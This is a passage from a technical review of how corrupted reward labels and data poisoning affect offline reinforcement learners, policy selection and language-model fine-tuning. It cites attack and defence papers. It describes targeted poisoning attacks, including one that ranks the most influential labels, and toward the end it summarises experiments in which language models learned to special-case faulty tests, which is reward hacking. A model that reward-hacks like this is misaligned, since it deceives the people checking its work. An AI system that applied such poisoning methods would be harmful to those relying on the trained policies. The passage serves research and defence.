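| walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 31.9 | 78.7 | 60.2 | 37.5 | −0.2 | 19.3 |
| hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 86.1 | 19.2 | 0.7 | 26.7 |
| Total | 488.4 | 331.4 | 414.3 | 402.6 | 359.4 | 99.3 | 271.5 |

The policy contrast attack lowered the learners' scores by 157 points in total, and random inversion lowered them by 74. Hopper medium-replay accounts for 60 of those 74 points. On the other five datasets, random inversion lowered scores by a total of 14 points, compared with 102 for the policy contrast attack. The difference is clearest for IQL on walker2d medium-replay, where the score fell from 80.2 to 31.9 under the policy contrast attack but only to 78.7 under random inversion.

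Other attacks sometimes did more damage than the policy contrast attack. Random policy promotion reduced IQL to 1.7 on the halfcheetah medium-replay data, where the policy contrast attack left it at 37.8. On hopper medium-replay, both random policy inversion and plain random inversion did more harm. If we take the most damaging limited attack in each row, the total falls from 331.4 to about 284, so the higher figure overstates how well these learners would score against an attacker who happened to choose the most damaging attack each time. Each dataset also has only one learner, so we cannot tell from the table whether the algorithm or the data is responsible for a weakness.

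The attack still worked when Xu, Gumaste and Singh cut its total budget to that of a 20% random inversion, and it did more damage at 40%. Lowering the limit on each label spread the changes over more records and made the attack slightly more effective, so a check for very large individual errors would give little protection. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, still describes this attack as the general black-box attack on the rewards of an offline dataset.

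### Full inversion and the protection the data give

Inverting every label needs more than three times the total budget of the other attacks. It is a useful test of the data because a learner that maximises the inverted rewards finds nearly the worst policy the data support. In these tests, none of the limited attacks lowered a learner's score below its score under full inversion.

That floor depends heavily on the dataset. CQL's score fell from 81.8 to 67.7 on walker2d medium, where the data comes from a single policy, but from 85.2 to 0.7 on hopper medium-replay, which mixes data from many policies. Positive data bias predicts this pattern. The bias also limits smaller attacks. On walker2d medium, the policy contrast attack could lower the score by at most about 14 points, and it lowered it by 9.

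Li and colleagues also tested CQL on the same dataset with negated rewards, and it scored only 14.5. The difference probably comes from the falls, which Li and colleagues had deleted and Xu, Gumaste and Singh left in, although the two studies also used different code and settings. Deleting the falls ruined CQL's performance even with true rewards, and a larger network did not help.

When falls are left in the data, the number of early falls affects how far inverted rewards can lead a learner to fall immediately. Li and colleagues report that recorded episodes last an average of 840 out of 1,000 steps in walker2d medium, but only 197 in hopper medium-replay and 276 in walker2d medium-replay. In the two medium-replay datasets, a learner can fall early while staying well within the recorded behavior, and both learners scored close to a random agent.

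IQL's score dropped to 1.1 on the halfcheetah medium-replay data, even though halfcheetah cannot fall. Li and colleagues reported a score of 18.1 for IQL with negated rewards on the same data, only about half of BC's score even after tuning.

### Learners that make less use of the rewards

The attack's theory excludes learners that ignore rewards. Xu, Gumaste and Singh argue that a rational user would choose an algorithm that learns efficiently from the rewards. The BC column allows a rough check, since BC ignores rewards. Under the policy contrast attack, all six learners still scored above BC, by 2 to 29 points. Three of those gaps are five points or less, about the difference between BC's averages in two earlier studies.

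Against the most damaging limited attack in each row, two of the six learners fell below BC, and the six learners' combined lead over BC shrank to about 13 points. Under full inversion, all six scored below BC. BC is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who expects a determined attacker, but it was not clearly better against the limited attacks on these datasets.

Weighted imitation should be less robust than plain imitation but more robust than other offline reinforcement learning methods. Xu, Gumaste and Singh tested four algorithms on poisoned hopper medium-expert data: TD3+BC, CQL, ReBRAC and AWAC, a form of weighted imitation. The attack harmed all four, but AWAC did much better than the others. That was only one dataset, and IQL, which also weights recorded actions, did much worse on walker2d medium-replay, so this weighting is not enough to make a method safe.

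### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) tested an attack on walker2d that makes the largest changes to records whose value estimates are furthest from their targets. At its most damaging setting, the attack reduced CQL's return from 3,718 to 681, while random changes of equal size reduced it to 3,152. IQL's return fell from 1,779 to 1,197 under the attack and to 1,746 under random changes. IQL lost a smaller share of its return and ended with a higher return than CQL, although its return on clean data was less than half of CQL's. The attack is not limited to rewards, so these results support the general claim that poisoning does more damage when the attacker chooses which records to change, but they do not measure the effect of poisoning rewards alone.

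*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a malicious data provider who attacks the dataset's coverage. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) extends poisoning to the human preference data used to train language models.

Some tasks resist poisoning because of their structure. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether a task can be poisoned when its rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The test covers online learners that keep collecting data, and attacks whose total corruption grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Such an attack must leave rewards unchanged for the actions of the target policy, the one the attacker wants learned, because the learner will take those actions nearly all the time.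 The attack exists only if some other reward function in the linear family keeps those rewards the same and makes the target policy's actions strictly better than the alternatives in every state that policy reaches.

Suppose the reward is θx, where x is 1 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, and θ is truly 1. To promote the second action without changing its reward of 0.5, the attacker must keep θ at 1, but then the first action still has the higher reward, so the attack cannot succeed with only a small amount of corruption. If each action had its own reward parameter, the attacker could lower the first action's reward without affecting the second's.

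The result does not carry over directly to a fixed dataset, where the attacker needs to change each record only once and can also change the target action's labels. Labels of −1 and −0.5 fit the same linear family and rank the second action higher. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues still found that their test predicted which standard benchmark environments were hard to poison, even though these are only approximately linear.

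### Reasoning backwards from the poisoned rewards

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, in Euclidean distance, that gives the target policy a lead of at least ε over every alternative. Some alternatives then trail the target by exactly ε. The learner can use this to work out which original rewards would have led to the observed ones, and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across those possible rewards.

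Take two actions in one state, with A truly worth 1 and B worth 0. To put B ahead by 0.1, the cheapest attack moves both values by 0.55, so the learner sees 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. If the learner knows that ε is 0.1, it can infer that the true values are 0.45 + α and 0.55 − α for some α of at least zero. A policy that chooses A with probability p then has a true score of

0.45p + 0.55(1 − p) + α(2p − 1).

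If p is below 0.5, a large α makes the score arbitrarily bad. Setting p = 0.5 gives the best worst-case score, which is 0.5. An undefended learner would choose B and score 0, while behavior cloning on the one-state dataset scores 0.9.

In general, the defended policy's true score is guaranteed to be at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards, but not to be close to the best policy's score. Without a further condition on the task, the defended policy can even do worse than the attacker's target. In a four-state example, it did better than the target, with a true score of 0.03 compared with −0.42, but the best policy scored 0.34.

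The defence also needs an upper limit on ε. If the limit is too low, the learner adopts the attacker's target. If it is too high and the data are clean, the learner may abandon the best policy. For example, if B had truly been worth 0.55 and A 0.45, the learner would have lost 0.05 by the same reasoning. An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it by changing the rewards enough to give the target a larger lead.

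Banihashem and colleagues tested the method on small tasks with known transition probabilities. It consistently improved on the undefended policy when the limit was high enough. Random noise added after the attack made the defense less effective, because the defense depends on detecting exact ties, which noise hides. Labels in real datasets are usually noisy, and nobody has yet shown that the method works with neural networks on the D4RL robot tasks.

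### Certificates

Certified defences assume a limit on how much of the data the attacker can change, but nothing about the attacker's aims. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the trajectories into separate subsets, trains a policy on each, and lets these policies vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a subset based only on its contents, so adding or removing one trajectory affects only one policy.

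Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote to brake and 15 to accelerate. If nine votes switched from braking to accelerating, braking would still win 26 to 24, so the decision is safe against nine added or removed trajectories. Editing the rewards in a trajectory counts as removing one and adding another, so the decision is safe against four edited trajectories.

COPA certifies how many changes to the data an action in a given state can withstand, and it certifies a lower bound on the total reward of an episode. It finds the lower bound by searching every course the episode could take if the attacker changed the closest votes. Pooling votes from several recent states can make narrow decisions safer. These methods do not improve a policy that was already poor, and each voting policy learns from only a fraction of the data.

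Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that COPA works only with discrete actions and deterministic environments. They remove both restrictions with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training so that no small group of records can greatly affect the result. If returns lie between 0 and b, the expected return after poisoning is at least

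e^(−ε) × (clean return − bδ),

where ε and δ are now privacy parameters that depend on how many records the attacker may change. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.001, b = 100 and a clean return of 80, the guarantee is about 48.

In their experiments, the certified loss stayed within 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, while the limit for COPA was 0.008% of the data. Both methods' certificates also cover altered states and actions.

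## Corruption that enters before or after training: demonstrators, learned rewards and model choice

A cloned policy depends on rewards only through the states and actions in its training data. False rewards can still affect what a demonstrator does, which episodes people keep, which trained policy they deploy and what that policy learns afterwards.

### Demonstrators who followed a wrong reward

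*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a learning program controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The true reward favours short commutes, but the program was rewarded for the average speed of all cars. It learned to stop its car permanently on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then kept moving fast because it no longer had to make room for merging cars, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrived. The median true return was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for a policy trained to imitate a standard model of human driving.

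Laidlaw and colleagues did not clone the stopped car, but with enough recordings, a clone would almost certainly stop on the ramp too, whatever the reward labels. Correct labels would give stopping a low reward, but an offline reinforcement learner could find something better only if the recordings also contained some successful merging.

The one-state dataset, with 90 records of the good action A and 10 of the bad action B, illustrates the size of the effect. Weighted imitation with β = 3 on fully inverted labels produces a policy that chooses A with probability 0.309. If that policy becomes the demonstrator for a new dataset, a clone of it also scores 0.309, even if every new label is correct. If a second weighted imitator learns from the new data, again with inverted labels, its policy chooses A with probability of about 0.02, and any clone of this second policy scores the same.

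*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this kind of repeated retraining, in which each dataset comes from the most recently deployed policy and a fraction of the rewards and next states may be false. It assumes that the recorded states and actions are accurate, but these can still reflect earlier false rewards, because those rewards helped determine which policy was deployed. The analysis also requires every deployed policy to keep visiting all states and actions, for example by mixing in some random behaviour. In the one-state example, this would keep action A in the data.

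Human demonstrators also respond to incentives. If a company pays couriers per delivery, they have a reason to hurry, and a policy cloned from recordings of their driving will learn to hurry. This, too, is an argument rather than an experimental result.

The closest measurement covers poor demonstrators in general. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) doubled the size of four simulated control datasets by adding episodes from low-performing policies. Clones trained on all the data scored 20% to 37% lower than clones trained on the original data. The added policies had not necessarily learned from wrong rewards, but bad demonstrations affect a clone in the same way whatever caused them.

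### Rewards that decide what is recorded

A dataset without reward labels may still have been selected using rewards. For their control tasks, Żołna and colleagues ranked stored episodes by true return, randomly drew a tenth of the top 20% as demonstrations and then discarded the rewards. For their robot-arm tasks, they drew from the successful episodes, defined as those in which at least half the steps had a reward of 1. Their rewards were correct, but if they had been wrong, the clone would have been trained on the wrong demonstrations, and the remaining data would not have shown why.

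They did not test selection by false rewards, but in the one-state example it would have the same effect as the return filter on inverted labels. An archive of only the records labelled 1 would contain the 10 records of B and permanently lose the 90 records of A. Someone who filters inside the learner instead still has all the records, and can correct the rewards and train again.

Rewards can also determine when an episode ends. Suppose a recorder ends an episode whenever the reward drops sharply, because that usually means a crash, and a faulty sensor causes a false alarm on 1% of steps. Of 100 episodes that should last 100 steps, about 61 will still be running after 50 steps and 37 at the end. The clone has about a third of the intended examples for the last part of the task, where its accumulated mistakes are likely to have taken it furthest from familiar states. If the false alarm always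 occurs in the same place, such as a narrow doorway, the dataset will contain no examples from beyond the doorway, however many episodes the recorder collects.

Li and colleagues showed, in a grid world with a key and lava, that a pessimistic learner's success can depend on when recording stops. False stopping signals might harm a clone, but so far this has only been argued, not demonstrated.

### Rewards learned from demonstrations

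When a dataset has few demonstrations and many episodes of unknown quality, a learner can use the demonstrations to produce reward labels for the rest. Żołna and colleagues call their version ORIL. It has three steps:

1. Train a reward model to give high values to states from demonstrations and low values to states from unlabelled episodes.
2. Use the model to label every state in both sets.
3. Train a policy on the labelled data with an offline method that clones only the recorded actions its Q-function rates above the policy's own.

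ORIL ignores any rewards in the original data, so false reward labels cannot affect it directly. But its first step treats every unlabelled episode as a failure, and some are successes. In the robot-arm data, about 2,000 of the 8,000 episodes for each task succeeded, but only 161 to 298 were used as demonstrations, so most successes ended up in the unlabelled set. The simplest labelling scheme, flat rewards, gives every demonstration state a reward of 1 and every other state 0, so every state in these unlabelled successes gets 0. A reward model that memorises the demonstrations does the same.

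ORIL reduces the problem with positive-unlabelled learning. If a share η of the unlabelled data is as good as the demonstrations, the reward model's loss on the bad data equals its loss on all the unlabelled data minus η times the loss it would have on the demonstrations if they were labelled bad. The learner can compute both terms without knowing which unlabelled episodes are good. ORIL also trains the reward model on only half of the unlabelled episodes, so that the model cannot memorise all of them. The table gives the average returns.

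| Robot-arm task | BC, demonstrations only | BC, all data | Flat rewards | ORIL | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box | 180 | 158 | 302 | 305 | 325 |
| insertion | 139 | 146 | 100 | 260 | 302 |
| slide | 181 | 103 | 58 | 214 | 312 |
| stack banana | 129 | 210 | 208 | 257 | 300 |

On two tasks, flat rewards produced worse policies than either form of cloning. On the box task, flat rewards did almost as well as ORIL, so such false labels are not always harmful.

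Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data*, use the same idea in a method called ROIDA. A classifier estimates the probability d that a recorded state and action came from an expert, and the learned reward is

log(d / (1 − d)),

with d restricted to between 0.1 and 0.9, so that rewards lie between about −2.2 and 2.2. ROIDA clones the records with a reward above 1, along with the demonstrations. It also trains a Q-function on the learned rewards, to guide the policy back towards states that the expert visited.

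The result depends on η, which the user has to supply. Suppose the demonstrations contain only action A and the unlabelled data are the one-state dataset. An ideal classifier gives A a probability of η/0.9. With the correct η of 0.9, A gets the highest possible reward, 2.2. With η = 0.5, the probability is 0.56 and the reward is 0.22, so ROIDA would not clone any of the 90 good records.

Ghosh and colleagues combined five expert trajectories with 1,000 from random policies and hid up to five more expert trajectories among the random ones. They compared positive-unlabelled learning with an ordinary classifier, which treats the hidden expert data as bad. With no hidden expert trajectories, the halfcheetah scores were nearly the same (15.9 for positive-unlabelled learning and 15.7 for the ordinary classifier). With five hidden, positive-unlabelled learning scored 24.7 and the ordinary classifier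 scored 16.7. The average differences across the four simulated robots were only about three to four points, and the results varied considerably between seeds.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested ORIL, which did far worse on their data than on the data in the original ORIL paper. On hopper, it averaged 12.5, while a policy cloned from the five demonstrations alone scored 67.2. Using a learned reward can therefore produce a worse policy than ignoring the unlabelled data.

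In all these experiments, the errors were good data labelled as bad. None put bad trajectories among the demonstrations, which would probably do more damage. If someone had picked the demonstrations by inverted labels, the demonstrations would contain only B. With η = 0.1, an ideal classifier would then give B a reward of 2.2 and A a reward of −2.2, so a mistake about a few demonstrations would put a false reward on every record of A.

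A learner can still use recorded rewards that are only partly right. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) learn a correction to the recorded rewards by solving two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the best pessimistic policy for the corrected rewards. The outer problem is to adjust the correction until that policy visits states and actions about as often as a small set of expert trajectories does. Unlike ordinary imitation, this method can use correct information in the recorded rewards, but it also depends on the expert trajectories actually coming from an expert.

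### Weighting by a small verified dataset

Density-ratio weighted cloning also relies on a trusted sample, but uses it to weight the imitation instead of producing rewards. Pandian and Baheri train the policy as follows:

1. Set aside a small reference set of trajectories that someone has checked.
2. Train a discriminator, on equal numbers from each set, to output the probability d that a trajectory came from the reference set and not the main dataset.
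3. Give each trajectory in the main dataset the weight d/(1 − d), restricted to between 0.001 and 2.
4. Fix the weights and clone the main dataset, multiplying each trajectory's loss by its weight.

For an ideal discriminator, d/(1 − d) equals a trajectory's frequency in clean data divided by its frequency in the main dataset. If each record of the one-state dataset is a trajectory and the reference set contains only A, then A gets a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and B gets 0.001. The weighted clone chooses A with a probability of about 0.9999, instead of 0.9. If the reference set wrongly contains only B, then B gets the maximum weight of 2, A gets 0.001, and the clone chooses B more than 99% of the time.

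This advantage can disappear if the discriminator's input includes the reward labels. Suppose every reference record shows A with label 1, and someone inverts all the labels in the main dataset. Every record of A in that dataset then has label 0, so no main record resembles a reference record. All the weights fall to 0.001, and the method reduces to plain cloning, with a score of 0.9. Leaving the labels out of the input would avoid this.

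Pandian and Baheri describe their error bounds as independent of the contamination rate, but this holds only if the upper limit C on trajectory weights is high enough. If a fraction α of the main dataset is bad, the correct weight of a clean trajectory can be as high as 1/(1 − α). The limit of 2 therefore allows for at most 50% contamination. At 80% the limit would have to be 5, and at 100% no limit is high enough. Raising C also loosens the bounds, because one term grows with C and another, for the discriminator's errors, grows with (1 + C)², which is 9 at C = 2 and 36 at C = 5.

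In tests on four simulated robots, the method kept more than 80% of its performance on clean data when up to 60% of trajectories were contaminated. With inverted rewards, it kept 80% to 90% on halfcheetah and on ant, a four-legged robot. The reference set contained 20% of the expert trajectories, which is a lot for a person to verify.

The absolute returns are hard to interpret. The main data came from the medium halfcheetah dataset, yet the weighted clone earned more than 10,000 even with every trajectory's actions corrupted. That is about 83 on D4RL's normalised scale, twice the score of the recorded medium behaviour. Returns of 6,000 to 6,500 on walker2d are well above D4RL's expert reference of about 4,600. The data or the environments may have differed from the standard ones. The paper's summary also reports that plain cloning loses about 0.8% of its performance for each 1% of contamination,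 which cannot be true of reward corruption because plain cloning doesn't use rewards.

Pandian and Baheri do not report how well a policy cloned from the reference set alone performs. Ghosh and colleagues made that comparison for a related method, DWBC, which also uses a discriminator to weight the cloning loss. On a task in which a simulated hand moves a ball, a policy cloned from 50 expert trajectories alone scored 33. DWBC scored 35 when the additional data contained no expert trajectories and 63 when they contained 50. This kind of weighting helps mainly when the untrusted dataset contains good behaviour.

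### Choosing among trained policies

Training usually produces many candidate policies, from different algorithms, settings and stages of training. If nobody can try them out, the choice has to be based on recorded data. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard approach, which is to estimate each policy's return from the data (off-policy evaluation) and pick the policy with the highest estimate. This uses the reward labels even if the candidates were trained without them.

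In the one-state dataset, the estimate for a policy is the average label of each action, weighted by how often the policy chooses that action. The table gives the estimates for three policies.

| Policy | True score | Random flips | 11 chosen flips | All inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 1 | 0.70 | 0.989 | 0 |
| clone, A with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| always B | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

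Random flips leave the order intact. The 11 chosen flips reverse it, so the person choosing would discard a clone with a true score of 0.9 and deploy a policy with a true score of 0. This happens even though the attack cannot affect the clone itself.

Policies that differ most from the recorded behaviour are the easiest to misjudge. Importance sampling, a common form of off-policy evaluation, weights each record by the evaluated policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's. For the policy that always chooses B, this ratio is 1/0.1, so each record of B counts ten times. One false label on B therefore changes that policy's estimate by 0.1 and the clone's by 0.01. The ratios multiply across steps, so two such steps give a weight of 100.

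Temporal-difference learning, another standard method, estimates a policy's value by moving the value of each state towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, prove that if an attacker can replace each reward with probability ε, the estimates can converge to anything the attacker wants. Like least squares, the method has no protection against a few very large errors. For example, if the true reward is always 0.5, an attacker can raise the average reward to 1 by setting 1% of the rewards to 50.5.

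Their repair, Robust-TD, replaces the averages with medians of means and limits the size of each update. Its mean squared error has one part that shrinks with more data and another of order ε, the probability that a reward is corrupted. They prove that no method can avoid an error of that order. The guarantee assumes that ε is the same for every reward, so it does not cover the attack that falsified all 10 of B's labels. Robust-TD also learns from data that the evaluated policy produces, which someone choosing among new policies does not have.

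In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked five evaluation methods on medical and control simulations. Changing 3% to 5% of the recorded states produced errors of more than 340% in the estimated value of an HIV treatment policy. Random changes of the same size had little effect. Two forms of importance sampling that rescale the weights to sum to 1 were usually the most robust, though both had errors of around 100% in some tests on the mountain-car task.

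These experiments changed only states, so they are indirect evidence about corrupted rewards. But the attack method also applies to rewards. Lobo and colleagues derive a formula for how strongly each reward label affects the estimate produced by one of the five methods. The formula does not contain the rewards, so an attacker could find the most influential labels from the states and actions alone.

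*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that offline algorithms are sensitive to their settings, but that recorded data can rank the resulting policies reliably if the user chooses the algorithm and evaluation method carefully. This ranking requires trustworthy reward labels. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that most offline papers avoid the selection problem by reporting results for the best settings. These benchmark scores leave out the harm that false labels do during selection. No one has measured how often false rewards would lead a user to pick a worse policy in practice.

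Someone who trains only clones can choose among them without rewards by selecting the one that best predicts recorded actions held back from training. This tests how closely a clone resembles its demonstrator, but not whether the demonstrator performed well, and it cannot be used to compare a clone with a policy designed to depart from the data.

### Fine-tuning a clone on rewards

The program that stopped its car on the on-ramp started as a policy cloned from ordinary driving. Laidlaw and colleagues also fine-tuned cloned policies for two other simulated tasks, managing lockdowns in a pandemic and giving insulin to diabetic patients. The pandemic reward left out the political damage caused by some decisions, and the insulin reward put the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The table gives median true returns over five seeds, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

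| Task | Cloned policy | Fine-tuned on the wrong reward | With a penalty on actions | With a penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, fine-tuning made all three clones much worse. Each wrong reward had seemed reasonable because it correlated with the true reward on the states and actions that the original policy visited. In ordinary driving, for example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The correlation broke down when fine-tuning took the policy into situations that the original policy rarely encountered.

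The penalties discourage the policy from moving away from its starting policy. A penalty on actions compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state, while a penalty on visits compares how often they reach each state or take each action there. The difference matters in long tasks. For example, giving slightly less insulin at every step barely changes the action probabilities but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

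Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the original policy, G the gain in the wrong reward, measured in standard deviations of that reward, and χ² a measure of how far the visits have shifted. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

With r = 0.8 and G = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.5 if χ² = 1. If χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so it no longer guarantees an improvement.

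The penalised results in the table use the best penalty strength for each task, judged by the true reward. The strength mattered greatly in traffic, where one setting of the visit penalty gave a median true return of −1,150 and a quarter of that strength gave −54,350. A user without the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way, and would again face the problem of selecting policies with false labels.

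*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a similar penalty in four grid worlds. In many cases, no penalty strength ranked a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a policy that exploits the wrong reward. For example, suppose that under the wrong reward the starting policy has a return of 10, the policy trained on the true reward 12 and the exploiting policy 30, and that their distances from the starting policy are 0, 1 and 3. The strength must be below 2, or the penalty cancels the second policy's improvement of 2 over the starting policy. But it must be above 9 to rank the exploiting policy below the second one.

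Random reward errors are less dangerous for fine-tuning than a wrong reward formula. In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, 30% of the original records were corrupt, and each new trajectory had a 0.5 probability of being corrupted. The robot acted in an uncorrupted environment, and the errors entered when the program stored the results. The table averages the results of the tests with random reward corruption on halfcheetah, walker2d and hopper.

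| Fine-tuning method | Before, starting from IQL | After | Before, starting from Robust IQL | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continue the same algorithm | 58.1 | 77.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| policy expansion | 58.1 | 79.0 | 66.1 | 83.0 |
| robust policy expansion | 58.1 | 83.3 | 66.1 | 91.6 |

Policy expansion keeps the original policy fixed and trains a second one alongside it. At each step, each policy proposes an action, and the program usually takes the one with the higher Q-value. The robust version also penalizes actions that have below-average Q-values and that the proposing policy rarely chooses. The paper found that corrupted data give policies a long tail of such actions. These actions do little harm in offline evaluation, which uses only the most probable action, but they waste time when the policy explores.

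All the averages rose, although continuing with Robust IQL lowered the hopper score from 72.9 to 68.3. Random errors leave the better action with the higher average reward, so new experience can still improve the policy. If the formula were wrong, the Q-function would learn the wrong ranking of actions, and the added penalty could suppress the good ones.

These tests started from IQL and Robust IQL, which both provide a Q-function along with the policy. A policy trained by plain behavior cloning has no Q-function and would have to learn one from the corrupted rewards, so it might improve more slowly or get worse at first. The paper does not test this.

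## Language models: fine-tuning on selected outputs, preferences and noisy graders

A language model is also a policy. If we treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as one action, each episode lasts one step, as in the one-state example. A false label then can't spread through the values of later states, but it can still change which responses the model learns to produce.

The labels come from people or from a grader, which is a program or a second model that accepts or rejects each response. A maths grader compares the final answer with an answer key, and a code grader runs tests. The main training methods use these labels differently.

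| Training method | Counterpart in control tasks | What the labels decide |
|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning | behaviour cloning | nothing |
| fine-tuning on accepted outputs | filtered cloning | which responses to copy |
| direct preference optimisation (DPO) | offline learning from comparisons | which of two responses is better |
| reinforcement learning with a grader | online reinforcement learning | the reward for each new response |

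*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) defines the supervised fine-tuning loss as the behaviour cloning loss with responses as the actions, so the loss contains no label. The first three methods can all work from a fixed dataset, but reinforcement learning keeps sampling new responses from the current model, so the grader's error rate can change as the model learns.

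### Copying what a grader accepts

Suppose a share p of a model's outputs are correct, and a grader accepts correct outputs with probability t and incorrect ones with probability f. The accepted set is then correct at rate

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.5, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. Filtering multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f, which is 9 here. If the model solves a problem only 1% of the time, the same grader raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:11, so about 92% of the accepted solutions are still wrong.

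Sampling more outputs leaves that proportion unchanged but brings more hard problems into the training set. In this example the grader accepts 10.8% of the outputs on the hard problem, so one sample would usually leave the problem out of the dataset, while 32 samples give it a 97% chance of contributing at least one solution, probably a wrong one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect when a grader's verdicts determine which responses DPO treats as good and bad.

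Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured the harm from false acceptances. They started with a version of Qwen3-4B that solved 20.4% of held-out programming problems and fine-tuned it on 1,300 of its own programs. They varied the share of programs that passed every test while keeping the number of programs and the set of problems fixed.

| Share of training programs that were correct | 100% | 87.5% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
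|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on held-out problems, in points | 7.39 | 6.32 | 5.37 | 3.59 | 1.89 |

The gain was almost proportional to the share of correct programs. In a related experiment, training on programs that each failed at least one test lowered accuracy by only 0.10 points, although the model solved fewer problems at least once in eight attempts. The model probably learned little from these programs because it already produced similar ones.

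Zhou and colleagues found that false rejections did little harm. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem changed the result by only −0.03 points, while making a quarter of the training set incorrect lowered it by 1.58. But they hid correct programs without letting in incorrect ones, and when f is zero, the accepted set is fully correct at any t. If f stayed at 0.1, cutting t from 0.9 to 0.225 would lower the correct share from 90% to 69% at p = 0.5. Discarding correct outputs therefore does little harm only if the grader also becomes stricter towards incorrect ones and enough outputs remain to train on.

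A second experiment in the same paper, on writing complete video games, included a filter that was useless. This lenient check accepted 887 of 888 projects, of which only 73 launched without errors, so t/f was almost exactly 1. After fine-tuning on a sample of these projects, the rate of error-free launches on new kinds of game was 8.6%, compared with 8.8% before. Fine-tuning on projects that passed a strict check raised the rate to 13.6% after one round and 42.2% after three.

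### Random and systematic grader errors

The formula gives the same result for two different kinds of grader. Suppose the first accepts a random 10% of incorrect outputs. The second accepts an incorrect output exactly when it has one particular flaw, which a tenth of the incorrect outputs have at the start. Both graders then start with f = 0.1, and both accept a random 90% of correct outputs. After one round of filtering and cloning with either grader, 90% of the model's outputs are correct.

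In the second round, the random grader multiplies the odds by 9 again and raises the share of correct outputs to 98.8%. For the other grader, all the remaining incorrect outputs have the flaw it accepts, so its f is now 1. Its share of correct outputs falls to 89.0% and keeps falling slowly, because the grader still rejects some correct outputs. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes this kind of self-training loop as a selection process that removes the errors a grader can detect and retains the others.

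The second grader would do more damage in reinforcement learning than in cloning. It gives flawed outputs an average reward of 1 and correct ones 0.9, so the policy with the highest expected reward produces only flawed outputs. Each round of cloning multiplies the odds of a correct output by 0.9, whereas reward maximisation favours shifting towards flawed outputs until no correct ones remain.

### Filtering with correct labels

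Even a perfect filter may fail to remove the tendency that produced the rejected outputs. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems whose prompts included several test cases, one of them wrong. A program can pass the wrong test only by special-casing it, returning the expected wrong answer for that input. When the model was also instructed to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, 28% of its responses contained special-casing.

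The experimenters sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with a language model and by hand. None of the 146 remaining training examples contained a special-cased program. When they fine-tuned the model on these examples with the instruction still in the prompts, it special-cased less. When they deleted the instruction from the prompts but kept the same responses, the fine-tuned model special-cased more than the original model did on new problems from the same task.

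The labels were correct, but they applied only to the final program, while behaviour cloning trains a model to copy the whole response, including the written reasoning. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Deleting the instruction also made the recorded state false, because the model had written those responses to a different prompt, and behaviour cloning has no protection against false states. The experiment did not include training on the programs alone, so it can't separate the effect of the reasoning from any effect of the programs themselves.

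The same examples increased special-casing in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates to begin with. But in every model, deleting the instruction led to more special-casing than keeping it. The experimenters thought this effect was almost certainly not why the leading models of the time exploited tests, and they had confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

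### What a flipped preference does

DPO learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. It starts from the formula behind weighted imitation,

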